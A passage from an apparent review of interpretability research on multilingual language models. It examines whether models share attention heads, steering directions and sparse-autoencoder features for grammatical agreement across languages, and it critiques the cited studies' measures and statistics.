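target-logit recovery = L_patched(right) − L_corrupted(right)

*Minimal-pair recovery* is the usual recovery score, calculated from the logit of the right form minus the logit of the wrong one.

The researchers average both measures over the prompts. The division in the recovery score does not affect the comparison between languages, because it rescales all of a language's heads by the same amount and a Pearson correlation does not depend on scale. The important difference is that the second measure subtracts the value for the wrong verb form. If a head's output changes with the pronoun but raises "hablo" ("I speak") and "hablas" ("you speak") equally, the head gets a positive score on the first measure and zero on the second, because it does not favor either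 form.

### Agreement heads across languages

On the minimal-pair measure, the 24 inflecting languages had an average correlation of 0.59. It was positive for every pair of subjects and in both directions:

| Subjects compared | Patching towards the second subject | Patching towards the first subject |
|---|---|---|
| "I" and "you" | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| "I" and "he" | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| "we" and "they" | 0.52 | 0.50 |
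| "he" and "they" | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The correlations vary widely around these averages. The standard deviation is 0.32, so a correlation of 0.3 or 0.9 between two languages would not be unusual. Still, the great majority of language pairs in each model family have positive correlations, so the similarity isn't confined to a few closely related languages.

Correlations between the same languages were lower and more variable on the target-logit measure. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share circuitry most when choosing between two inflected forms, and less when predicting the verb form more broadly. The lower correlations are also consistent with the target-logit measure picking up effects unrelated to agreement, which may vary by language.

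Only the target-logit measure can include non-inflecting languages such as Swedish and Chinese. In every model family, inflecting languages resembled each other on this measure much more than they resembled non-inflecting ones. Pairs of non-inflecting languages also had fairly low correlations. Gidi and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads a model uses depend on whether the language marks agreement.

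A less interesting explanation for the low scores is that they reflect noise. Swedish uses the same verb form in "jag talar" ("I speak") and "du talar" ("you speak"), so changing the pronoun should have little effect on the verb's score. If no head has much effect, the heatmap is mostly noise and won't correlate with any other. The low scores among non-inflecting languages support this explanation, because three of the six possible pairs are between Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which are so similar that a model would be unlikely to develop separate circuits for them.

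A split-half test would help settle the matter. If the heatmap from 25 Swedish prompts doesn't match the heatmap from another 25, its mismatch with the Spanish heatmap isn't evidence that the two languages use different circuits. Without such a test, the result supports only the claim that heads important for agreement matter less in languages without agreement, not that those languages have their own circuits for producing verbs.

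English offers a better comparison because the need for inflection varies within the same language. In all six models, English became more similar to the inflecting languages when the prompts required the third-person "-s". The shift was largest in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM, and smallest in Mistral and Llama 2.

In the table above, the four values for the pairs where English verbs change average 0.586, the same as the four for the pairs where they don't. This suggests that the English shift doesn't arise simply because languages look more alike on comparisons that involve "he". The check is only indirect, because those values come from the minimal-pair measure and the English result uses the target-logit measure. Still, the English shift is the study's best evidence that these heads respond to the grammatical operation and not to the language.

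Gidi and colleagues also followed a smaller BLOOM model from 1,000 to 300,000 training steps and found that correlations between languages tended to rise, sharply at first for some pairs and gradually for others. Tuning a finished model to follow instructions made no consistent difference. The model apparently comes to share these heads across languages while learning to predict text, although the correlations could also rise because the heads' effects become stronger and easier to measure.

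### How far to trust the similarity scores

The correlation of 0.59 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the study has no unrelated task to provide one, unlike Zhang and colleagues' comparison of English and Chinese. A suitable control would keep the prompt's layout but ask for something other than agreement, such as a synonym of the verb. Some heads probably matter for any prompt that names a verb and then asks for a word, and the study counts them as shared agreement heads. The contrast with non-inflecting languages partly makes up for the missing control, but only on the looser measure.

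Ignoring the scores' signs may also make languages look more alike than they are. In Gemma 2B, head 7 in layer 17 worked against the correct verb in both English and Spanish, so its scores had the same sign. Correlating the signed scores as well would show how often the signs differ in other languages.

The filter for correct answers also limits the conclusion. The study found that languages use similar heads when the model conjugates correctly, but the model may fail in a language because it doesn't use the shared heads there, and the filter removes those cases. Excluding failures is still reasonable when the aim is to find out how a model succeeds. Gidi and colleagues also checked whether accuracy could explain the similarity, and found that languages with similar accuracy could still differ noticeably in their overlap with others.

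The average of 0.59 rests on 11,622 comparisons, but these come from only 24 languages and six models, and each language appears in hundreds of them. Twenty of the languages are Indo-European, and the others are Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Turkish. Rahbar's analysis of the 17-language experiment shows how much this kind of repetition can matter. The benefit of steering seemed to decline with grammatical distance when all 272 pairs were counted as independent (p = 0.0006), but there was no evidence of a trend when Rahbar treated the 17 languages as the units (p = 0.155). Gidi and colleagues' average is not in doubt for the languages they tested, but it is weaker evidence about the world's other languages than the number of comparisons suggests.

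Gidi and colleagues checked whether the shared heads do the same thing in different languages by comparing how the heads divide their attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt. For heads that were among the top 20 in both languages, the average similarity was about 0.93, which the researchers call "exceptionally high".

That figure is less impressive than it looks. The paper doesn't name the similarity measure, but a natural choice for comparing such profiles is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The paper does report average profiles for inflecting and non-inflecting languages on the target-logit measure:

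| Languages | Pronoun | Infinitive | Rest of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Non-inflecting | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

Gidi and colleagues describe the difference between these two groups as stark. Yet their cosine similarity is:

(0.291 × 0.177 + 0.024 × 0.061 + 0.685 × 0.762) / (0.745 × 0.785) ≈ 0.98

The numbers in the denominator are the lengths of the two profiles, treated as vectors. A Pearson correlation gives 0.97. By either measure, two profiles that supposedly show different behaviour score higher than the 0.93 that supposedly shows the same behaviour.

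Averaging smooths out differences between individual heads, so 0.98 isn't an exact baseline for 0.93. But comparisons of single heads have the same problem. Suppose one head gives 30 per cent of its attention to the pronoun and 70 per cent to the rest of the prompt, while another gives all of its attention to the rest. Only the first can be fetching the subject's person and number directly from the pronoun, yet their cosine similarity is 0.92, because the large third category, the rest of the prompt, dominates the result.

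Much of the "rest of prompt" category may have nothing to do with the task. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the very first token, whatever it is. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that models do this to avoid mixing information from different positions too much. The effect is very strong in Llama 2 7B, one of the six models in the agreement study. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gives that model a score of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. If the first token accounts for most of the "rest of prompt" share, heads that do quite different things will have similar profiles. Leaving that token out and comparing the remaining attention would be more informative, as would reporting the similarity between two different important heads in the same language.

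A head's attention pattern doesn't fully show what the head does. Head 7 in layer 13 of Gemma 2B spreads its attention widely but still conveys whether the subject is singular or plural. Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified its function by examining what it wrote to the residual stream. Nobody has done that for the shared heads in the 24 inflecting languages.

### Feed-forward layers and ordinary sentences

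Gidi and colleagues study only attention heads and leave out the feed-forward layers, where languages differed both in Gemma 2B and in the past-tense experiment. They acknowledge that these layers may do important work after the heads have moved the subject information, and that prompts resembling a grammar exercise may not show how models handle agreement in normal text.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, partly fill both gaps. They used pairs of complete sentences, one grammatical and one not, and looked for the units (single entries in the residual stream after a given layer) that respond most differently to the two. For each grammatical phenomenon, they kept the top 1 per cent of units and measured what percentage of these two phenomena or two languages had in common. Two such sets would share 1 per cent of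 their units by chance.

In an English-language analysis of seven models, the researchers also searched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers separately. Agreement mainly involved feed-forward units, while some other phenomena, including those that link words far apart in a sentence, relied more on attention. A comparison restricted to attention heads therefore leaves out most of the units that respond to agreement, at least by this measure.

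Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared languages in Gemma 3 4B. On average, English and Russian shared 9.99 per cent of their agreement units, and English and Chinese shared 2.22 per cent. The Chinese figure covers pronouns and classifiers (words that Chinese places between a number and a noun), because Chinese verbs don't agree with anything. When the researchers split the sentences for a single phenomenon into two halves, the sets of units from each half overlapped on average by 83 per cent for English, 66 per cent for Russian and 82 per cent for Chinese. Unreliable measurement alone therefore doesn't explain the low overlap between languages.

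The researchers compared 90 languages on subject-verb number agreement alone. The overlap in units ranged from 71.84 per cent for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar syntax shared more units. As in Rahbar's data, the same language appears in many pairs, so the 1,586 points on the graph provide much less evidence than 1,586 independent points would. The method also finds units that respond to grammatical errors, and the model may not use those units to choose a verb. Removing the selected units in English reduced accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points across the seven models, compared with 1.68 for random units. However, the researchers didn't remove the units that two languages share and test both languages.

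The 10 per cent overlap between English and Russian need not conflict with the average correlation of 0.59 between heatmaps, because the two studies count very different things. The models in the agreement study have between 672 and 1,024 attention heads each, while Gemma 3 4B has 87,040 of the units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues examined. A single head writes to thousands of entries in the residual stream at once, so it can matter for agreement in both languages and still leave its clearest trace in different entries for each, especially once the feed-forward layers have begun turning the signal into Russian or English words.

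Low overlap between units also doesn't rule out a shared variable. The number signal in Gemma 2B is a direction, which can spread over many entries without being strong in any of them. A list of the top 1 per cent of units could miss it. To find out whether English and Russian encode "plural" in the same way, researchers would have to repeat the steering test with a direction taken from English sentences and check whether it changes the Russian verb.

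## Grammatical variables that can be moved from one language to another

Steering Spanish verbs with an English direction showed that Gemma 2B shares a signal for grammatical number between two fairly similar languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader version of that test, covering fifteen languages, four models and three constructions. They looked for directions that control a grammatical variable in one language, then checked whether the same directions control it in others.

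### Swapping one component of a vector

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's entire output, which may include much more than grammatical number. Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces only the part of a vector that lies along one direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis, meaning the researcher rewrites the vector in new coordinates and patches some of them.

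Suppose the model processes "The man near the cabinet" in one run and "The men near the cabinet" in another. Let b and s be the residual stream vectors from the two runs, at the same layer and position, and let a be a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces b with:

b + (s · a − b · a) a

The term s · a is the value of s along the direction a. If b · a is −2 and s · a is 3, the researcher adds five times a to b. This gives the singular sentence the plural sentence's value along a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged.

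The researchers start with a random direction. They make the swap, measure how likely the model is to predict "are", and adjust the direction to make "are" more likely, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They repeat this for 100 steps, using four pairs of sentences per step, and learn a separate direction for each layer and position they study.

To test transfer, they apply the direction learned from English to a pair of Italian sentences. Only the direction is taken from English, since b and s both come from Italian. If "è" ("is") changes to "sono" ("are"), the model must be distinguishing singular from plural along a similar direction in both languages. The directions needn't be identical, which is why transfer can be partial.

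Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose their direction in Gemma because the head's output varied most along it. DAS chooses a direction for its effect on the prediction, which makes it powerful but also more likely to mislead. In *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 English grammar tasks, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) found that DAS changed predictions more than any other method they tried. But it could also make a model produce arbitrary pairings of input and output. After they corrected for this, a simple linear classifier did better than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Results from DAS therefore need good controls.

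Boguraev and colleagues also use the benchmark's measure of success, which is called "odds" but is a logarithm:

odds = log [ (p(is) / p(are) before the swap) × (p(are) / p(is) after the swap) ]

If "is" has a probability of 40 per cent and "are" 10 per cent before the swap, the first ratio is 4. If "are" has 30 per cent and "is" 10 per cent afterwards, the second ratio is 3, and the result is log 12, or about 2.5. A result of zero means the swap had no effect. For most comparisons, the researchers take the highest value over all layers at a given position, which they call the max odds.

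### Three constructions in fifteen languages

| Construction | English | Italian | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man / The men near the cabinet", then "is / are" | "L'uomo / Gli uomini vicino alla tavola", then "è / sono" | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James / Mary lied because", then "he / she" | "Mario / Maria rise perché", then "lui / lei" | 13 |
| Filler-gap extraction | "I know that / what she saw", then "the" / full stop | "So che / cosa lei vide", then "il" / full stop | 7 |

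"I know what she saw" is an example of filler-gap extraction. The word "what" is the object of "saw", but it comes at the front of the clause. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "saw" the gap. Because the object has already appeared, the sentence can end after "saw". In "I know that she saw", the object is still missing, so a word like "the" is more likely to come next. The model has to keep track of the filler until it reaches the verb.

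The languages are English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Galician, Romanian, Russian, Bulgarian, Farsi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Only seven appear in all three tests, partly because some languages lack the relevant grammar. Chinese, Japanese and Korean appear only in the pronoun test, so the other two tests contain only Indo-European languages.

The evidence about the most distant languages thus comes from the least purely grammatical of the three variables. Unlike "man" and "men", "James" and "Mary" are not forms of one word, so to predict "he" or "she", the model has to distinguish names usually given to men from those usually given to women. A direction that transfers here could just as well represent the person's gender as the pronoun's.

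Of the four models, mGPT (61 languages) and Tiny Aya (more than 70) were built to be multilingual, while two small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 were not. All four are accurate enough at the grammar for the test, scoring at least 90 per cent on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction.

Directions learned in one language had a significantly larger effect in the other languages than in two controls, in every model and at every position in every construction. For the random-label control, the researchers checked whether the swap changed the model's preference between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give". For the other control, they applied a direction learned for one construction to a different one, such as a number direction to pronouns. A direction that merely disrupted the model, or pushed it towards whatever the second sentence predicted, should have affected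 the controls too.

As in Gemma, the swap worked at the first noun or name in early layers and at positions closer to the end of the prompt in later layers.

### Typological distance and training data

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured typological distance, or how much two languages differ in features such as word order, using a database called lang2vec. They then fitted a regression that predicts the max odds from this distance and the size of the model, while allowing for some languages and models to transfer better than others overall. The coefficients for distance were negative at all nine positions (p < 0.001 for each):

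| Construction | Coefficients, by position of the swap |
|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.577 (first noun), −0.558 (preposition), −0.432 (second noun) |
| Pronoun gender | −0.462 (name), −0.320 (verb), −0.498 ("because") |
| Filler-gap extraction | −0.544 (filler), −0.781 (subject), −1.04 (verb) |

Each number is the change in max odds when distance rises by one standard deviation. The measure is logarithmic, so −0.577 means the swap shifts the odds by a factor about 1.8 times smaller, and −1.04 means a factor about 2.8 times smaller. Model size had no significant effect by itself, though distance mattered slightly more in larger models at some positions.

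The filler-gap coefficients may be too steep. They are the largest of any construction, yet filler-gap transfer within a language family was no stronger than transfer in general. The paper doesn't say whether the regression excludes tests of a direction on its own language. Those tests have a distance of zero and very high odds, especially for filler-gap extraction, so including them would exaggerate the trend.

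Other studies nevertheless found the same pattern. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 57 languages and found a rank correlation of 0.46 between syntactic similarity and the overlap in agreement units. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship under more controlled conditions by training bilingual models on English and one of 15 other languages. They used 64 million sentences per language and removed most sentences that mixed languages. The overlap of neurons for English grammar depended on how similar the first language was to English, and more strongly when the model had trained longer on the first language before English was introduced. Every language had the same amount of text available, so a shortage of data in distant languages can't explain the result.

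All these studies take their distances from lang2vec, so they share any errors in it. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had to discard ten pairs of languages that lang2vec listed as maximally similar even though their features differed. Boguraev and colleagues found that grammatically similar languages also tend to share more related words and more tokens, and they had too little data to say which of these matters. Transfer between languages with different scripts still exceeded the controls, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation.

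The amount of training data seemed to matter less. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025), which studied only English, found that directions learned from common constructions transferred well to others, and that rare constructions benefited most from transfer. If languages behaved the same way, English would be a good source and Galician a good recipient.

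The researchers could test the effect of training data only on mGPT, because it was the only model whose training data was open. They used the number of documents in each language to estimate its share. Languages with more documents tended to transfer better to other languages, but the correlation was only 0.18 for number agreement and 0.36 for filler-gap extraction. Languages that were good sources were also good recipients. These "hub" languages tended to be the ones most similar to the rest of the sample, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 across the three constructions.

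Pronoun gender fits this account less well, because the number of documents had sizable correlations with both outward transfer (0.63) and inward transfer (0.77). It is also the only test that includes Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The correlations are each based on 7 to 13 languages, and the researchers call them suggestive. A hub in this sample may also simply be a typical European language, because most of the languages are European.

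### Grammar or word translation?

The prompts in different languages are close translations, so the transfer might have a less interesting explanation. An English direction might encode something like "the next word means 'are'", which the model might then express as "sono" in Italian. The languages would then share the meanings of particular words rather than a variable for grammatical number. Boguraev and colleagues raise this possibility and give two arguments against it.

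Their better argument comes from a test with new words. They applied the directions learned with "is" and "are" to the choice between "has" and "have", and did the same in the other languages. A direction that encoded only the meaning of "are" shouldn't help with "have". For number agreement, the directions still transferred between languages in all four models, significantly more than in either control.

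The same test is much less conclusive for filler-gap extraction, where the researchers replaced the full stop with a comma and "the" with words such as "a". Transfer was significantly above the random-label control in only 4 of 12 comparisons. They attribute this to having few languages and to dividing transfer by the effect within a language, which was unusually large for this construction. They could not run the test for pronoun gender because they had no suitable replacements for "he" and "she".

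Their other argument, that a direction for translating words shouldn't transfer better between grammatically similar languages, is less convincing. Similar languages also have more related words, and a model may well represent their vocabularies in more similar ways, so the trend with distance is consistent with both explanations.

In earlier work, an apparently abstract variable turned out to depend on particular words. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found what looked like a perfect representation of lexical entailment, the relation by which "dog" implies "animal". On closer examination, it could be broken down into representations of the individual words.

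A stricter control would train a direction on an arbitrary pairing in English, such as "the man" with "dog" and "the men" with "give", and then apply it to the Spanish equivalents. If the direction changed the model's prediction from "perro" to "dar", that would show that directions can transfer between languages without encoding any grammar. The existing random-label control doesn't test this, because the researchers trained the directions on the correct verbs and then tested them on unrelated words. For now, number agreement is the only construction with good evidence of a shared grammatical variable.

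Even there, DAS finds a direction that controls the variable, not the full mechanism that uses it. Boguraev and colleagues point out that Arabic has a dual form, for two of something, as well as a singular and a plural. This might make an English number direction work poorly in Arabic, but DAS would show only that transfer was weak, not the cause.

### Finding grammatical features without specifying them

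In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) split the model's vectors into thousands of directions without using any information about grammar. They then looked for the directions that mattered, rather than training one for each variable.

Single neurons are a poor starting point for this because they often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of more specific parts:

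x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Here x is the original vector and b is a constant. Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is a number showing how active that feature is. The network is trained to reconstruct x accurately while keeping almost every f at zero. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns. Brinkmann and colleagues used eight times as many features as x has entries.

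They trained autoencoders on the middle layer of two models. Over 90 per cent of the training text for Llama-3-8B was English, while the developers of Aya-23-8B designed it for 23 languages. The researchers then compared those 23 languages in three steps:

1. For each language and each grammatical property, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the property, such as past tense, from the model's internal state.
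2. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output and kept the 32 most influential.
3. They compared these lists between languages.

For some properties, up to half of the features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The two models gave similar results, so a model can apparently develop shared features without balanced training data.

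The researchers then removed features to see how much the classifiers depended on them. In Llama, removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced average accuracy to 61 per cent, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the quarter of these features that mattered in the most languages reduced it to 64 per cent. A small set of widely shared features therefore carries most of the information the classifiers use.

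This doesn't yet show that the model uses those features, because the researchers trained the classifiers themselves. To test whether it does, they changed a single feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set the feature to a multiple of its highest normal activation and checked whether the translation changed from present to past, singular to plural, or masculine to feminine.

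Editing one feature was often enough to make the change, and other grammatical properties usually stayed the same, but for some properties a single feature often failed. The strength of the intervention needed tuning for each language and property, and some translations turned into nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote. The edits show that certain features can control grammar in several languages, but not that the model normally relies on them as much as the classifiers do.

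The autoencoders may also overstate how much languages share. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text, so the autoencoders had little chance of learning a feature that is useful only in Chinese. Their reconstructions preserved 81 per cent of the model's predictive performance in Chinese, compared with 93 per cent in English, measured against a baseline of setting the vectors to zero.

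### Are sparse features real?

Boguraev and colleagues chose DAS partly because of two objections to sparse autoencoders. One is that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even in models that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with random weights and had another language model describe the features. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models. But the features from random models were simpler and tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while features from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

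This is a good reason not to trust a feature just because its description fits. It is a weaker objection to the translation experiment, because a model with random weights can't translate, let alone change the tense of a translation when a researcher adjusts one feature.

The other objection is that the features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. When they trained two with 131,000 features each on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features in one had a close match in the other. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's vectors, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

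Brinkmann and colleagues' autoencoders were considerably smaller and of a type that Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable, so the problem is probably less severe for them, but another training run could still split "plural" into different features and change the measured overlap. The translation results depend less on the training run, because a direction that changes tense in several languages does so whether or not another run would find it.

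### Agreement as a category of its own

In their search for individual units in the residual stream, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested 67 grammatical phenomena in English, so they could ask whether a model has general-purpose grammar units or separate units for different rules.

No unit in any of the seven models ranked in the top 1 per cent for all 67 phenomena. The most general unit, in Gemma 3 4B, did so for 52. Different tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this dog", "these dogs") shared an average of 69 per cent of their units. The figure was 40 per cent for subjects and verbs, and 23 per cent for words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. These three kinds of agreement overlapped with each other by 15 to 23 per cent, and with other phenomena by 6 to 8 per cent. Tests involving quantifiers shared only 2 per cent of their units.

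How much the units matter varies widely by model. Removing them reduced accuracy on the English tests by an average of 20.91 percentage points in Gemma, the model the researchers used to compare languages, but by only 0.76 points in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

The Russian results suggest that what the languages share is specific to agreement. Russian agreement units overlap by about 10 per cent with English agreement units, but by only 5 or 6 per cent with English units for other phenomena.

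For Chinese, most of the apparent sharing disappears in the same comparison. Chinese units for pronoun number overlapped with English agreement units by 1.04 per cent and with units for other English phenomena by 1.08 per cent. For pronoun gender, the figures were 0.93 and 1.10 per cent. All four are close to the chance level of 1 per cent. Only the units for classifier choice, which English grammar doesn't require, overlapped more with English agreement units (3.97 per cent) than with units for other English phenomena (2.32 per cent).

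Boguraev and colleagues included Chinese in their pronoun test, but they report the transfer as an average over all languages. Their results for English and Chinese alone would show whether the two languages share a gender direction that is not detected by counting units.

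## Why shared grammar circuits do not by themselves show shared concepts

In Gemma 2B, a direction taken from English sentences can switch Spanish verbs between singular and plural. One could easily infer from this that multilingual models work with concepts that belong to no particular language. Brinkmann and colleagues studied only grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, but they suggest that a model's internal lingua franca may be concepts rather than English words, though probably biased towards English. They also think it reasonable to expect that edits to a model in one language will carry over to others.

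In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) object that the studies by Ferrando and Costa-jussà and by Zhang and colleagues are "limited to syntactic tasks" and don't address how models represent concepts or recall them across languages.

Spelled out, the argument from grammar to concepts has four premises:

1. When a model handles the same grammatical task in two languages, the same components matter in both.
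2. If the same components matter, the model carries out the same computation in both languages.
3. If the computation is the same, it works on the same internal content.
4. What is true of grammatical content, such as "plural", is also true of word meanings and facts.

If all four premises hold, the model has language-agnostic concepts, meaning internal states with the same content and the same effects whatever language the text is in. The first premise has good support for the languages and prompts researchers chose, although Gidi and colleagues conclude that the sharing they found is "neither uniform nor fully language-agnostic". The other three premises need other kinds of evidence.

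### What an overlap score says about function

Two tasks in the same language can share most of their attention heads even when their content has nothing in common. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, Merullo and colleagues found that the names and colours circuits share 25 heads, with only four heads unique to the names circuit and three unique to the colours circuit.

Those seven heads direct the copying heads' attention. In the names task, they steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. In the colours task, three "content gatherer" heads attend to the question and steer the copying heads towards the colour of the right object. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about what picking one of the three colours at random would give.

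The heads that steer away from wrong answers were also active on the colours task, but they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent. The same change to a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to brought accuracy to 78.1 per cent. The two changes together produced the full rise to 93.7 per cent and caused no new errors. The copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, just as they attend less to the wrong name.

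Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years ("from the year 1741 to the year 17") shares essentially no heads with the names circuit. Because different tasks can use different heads, finding the same heads for English and Chinese names is informative, and the correlation of 0.72, against 0.48 for an unrelated English task, supports that. The overlap suggests that the two prompts need similar processing, but it provides little evidence about what the heads are processing.

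The shared components may also be limited to producing the final answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes this possibility in its own comparison of symbolic problems with versions in ordinary language. All the problems have "yes" or "no" answers, so attention heads that help with both versions could be weighing evidence or just producing the answer. Agreement prompts have the same weakness, since they all end with a choice between verb forms.

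Hanna and colleagues ran each task on the other tasks' circuits and found that circuits with a larger share of nodes in common generally did each other's tasks better, with a correlation of 0.86 across task pairs. But overlap did not reliably predict transfer in the middle of the range. The category and capitals circuits, with an overlap of 0.58, transferred far better in one direction than in the other. Two circuits for number tasks, one about price ranges and one about rising sequences, had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each did the other's task well.

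One reason is that an overlap score counts each connection as one edge among thousands, even though some connections matter far more than others. Hanna and colleagues tested a fast circuit-finding method that picks out largely the same components as slower, more reliable methods. On verb agreement, its circuits failed completely until the researchers allowed 1,000 edges, partly because it scored the connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer too low.

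For languages, the equivalent test would be to disrupt everything outside the English agreement circuit and see whether the model can still conjugate Spanish verbs. Gidi and colleagues couldn't do this because they scored individual heads rather than reconstructing a full circuit.

Low overlap between circuits is also an unreliable sign that they perform different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model only has to repeat a sequence of tokens, varying how common those tokens were in the training text. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but they worked almost equally well on each other's tokens. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared across most frequency bands were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuit's performance. A smaller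 experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern.

Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency produced different circuits. The search method removes connections one by one, and when a model has several routes that do the same job, small differences can determine which one remains. To check that they could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task where a cue indicates whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. In these models, the circuits differed in both structure and function.

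The low overlap between English and Russian agreement units is therefore weak evidence that the model handles agreement differently in the two languages.

### The same procedure with different content

Using the same procedure doesn't require sharing the same stored knowledge. GPT-2 and the Chinese model CPM use nearly the same procedure to find the right name, though they share no parameters. A multilingual model could likewise use one procedure for English and French while keeping separate representations of "cat" and "chat", or of France's capital in each language.

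The names task puts very little demand on stored knowledge, because the answer is already in the prompt. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, show that models can copy text without going through its meaning. They studied four models of about 7 billion parameters and ranked the attention heads in two ways:

- *Token copying* measures how much a head helps the model reproduce the next token of a random sequence.
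- *Concept copying* uses names and words that the tokenizer splits into pieces, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). It measures whether a head's output just before the word makes the second piece more likely, which suggests that the head is carrying the whole word.

The two rankings had few top heads in common. Feucht and colleagues then removed the top heads of each type and gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or match with synonyms or antonyms. In Llama 2 7B, removing the concept-copying heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing the token-copying heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, since it could use the other type of head. With 32 token-copying heads removed, the model began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly.

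The separation was weaker for single-token words, and removing the token-copying heads gave a less clear result in Pythia. Even so, the experiment shows why the names task is poor evidence about concepts. A model could produce "Mary" in either language by copying a token, without representing anything about Mary. Zhang and colleagues used single-token names, and some of the heads they identified also detect repeats in random sequences.

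Agreement takes a little more than copying, because the model has to turn the subject's number into the right verb form. But the number is also in the prompt, and in English and Spanish it can only be singular or plural. By contrast, to complete "The capital of France is", the model has to produce "Paris" from what it learned in training, because the word isn't in the prompt.

### Features that match but cannot be swapped

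If two languages share content, an internal value taken from one should be usable in the other. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this test with measures of similarity. They had five models solve primary-school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six.

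At each layer they studied, they trained two sparse autoencoders, the networks that split a model's vectors into features. The first learned only to reconstruct the vectors. The second also got a reward for producing similar features whenever the model was working on the same problem, whatever the language. Both used 128 features at a time. Bogdanov and Huang then compared languages in three ways:

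- *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the overall geometry of two sets of vectors. It is high if problems that lie close together in one language also lie close together in the other.
- The *shared fraction* is the share of the 128 active features that are active in both languages.
- The *swapping test* takes the features active in both languages, replaces their values in one language with those from the other, and measures how much the model's prediction changes.

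They measured the change in prediction by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Their main score is:

KL per shared feature = (average KL between languages − average KL within a language) / average number of shared features

A lower score means that the features are easier to exchange. The second autoencoder raised CKA at nearly every layer, but this often didn't make swapping less disruptive:

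| Model | Problems kept, out of 250 | Shared fraction, first autoencoder | Average rise in CKA with the second | Layers where KL per shared feature fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

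Llama had the largest rise in similarity, yet the swapping score improved at fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, the score got worse at every layer. When Bogdanov and Huang grouped all 78 layers by shared fraction, the second autoencoder improved the score at 49 per cent of layers where the shared fraction was below 15 per cent, 83 per cent of layers where it was 15 to 60 per cent, and 6 per cent of layers where it was higher.

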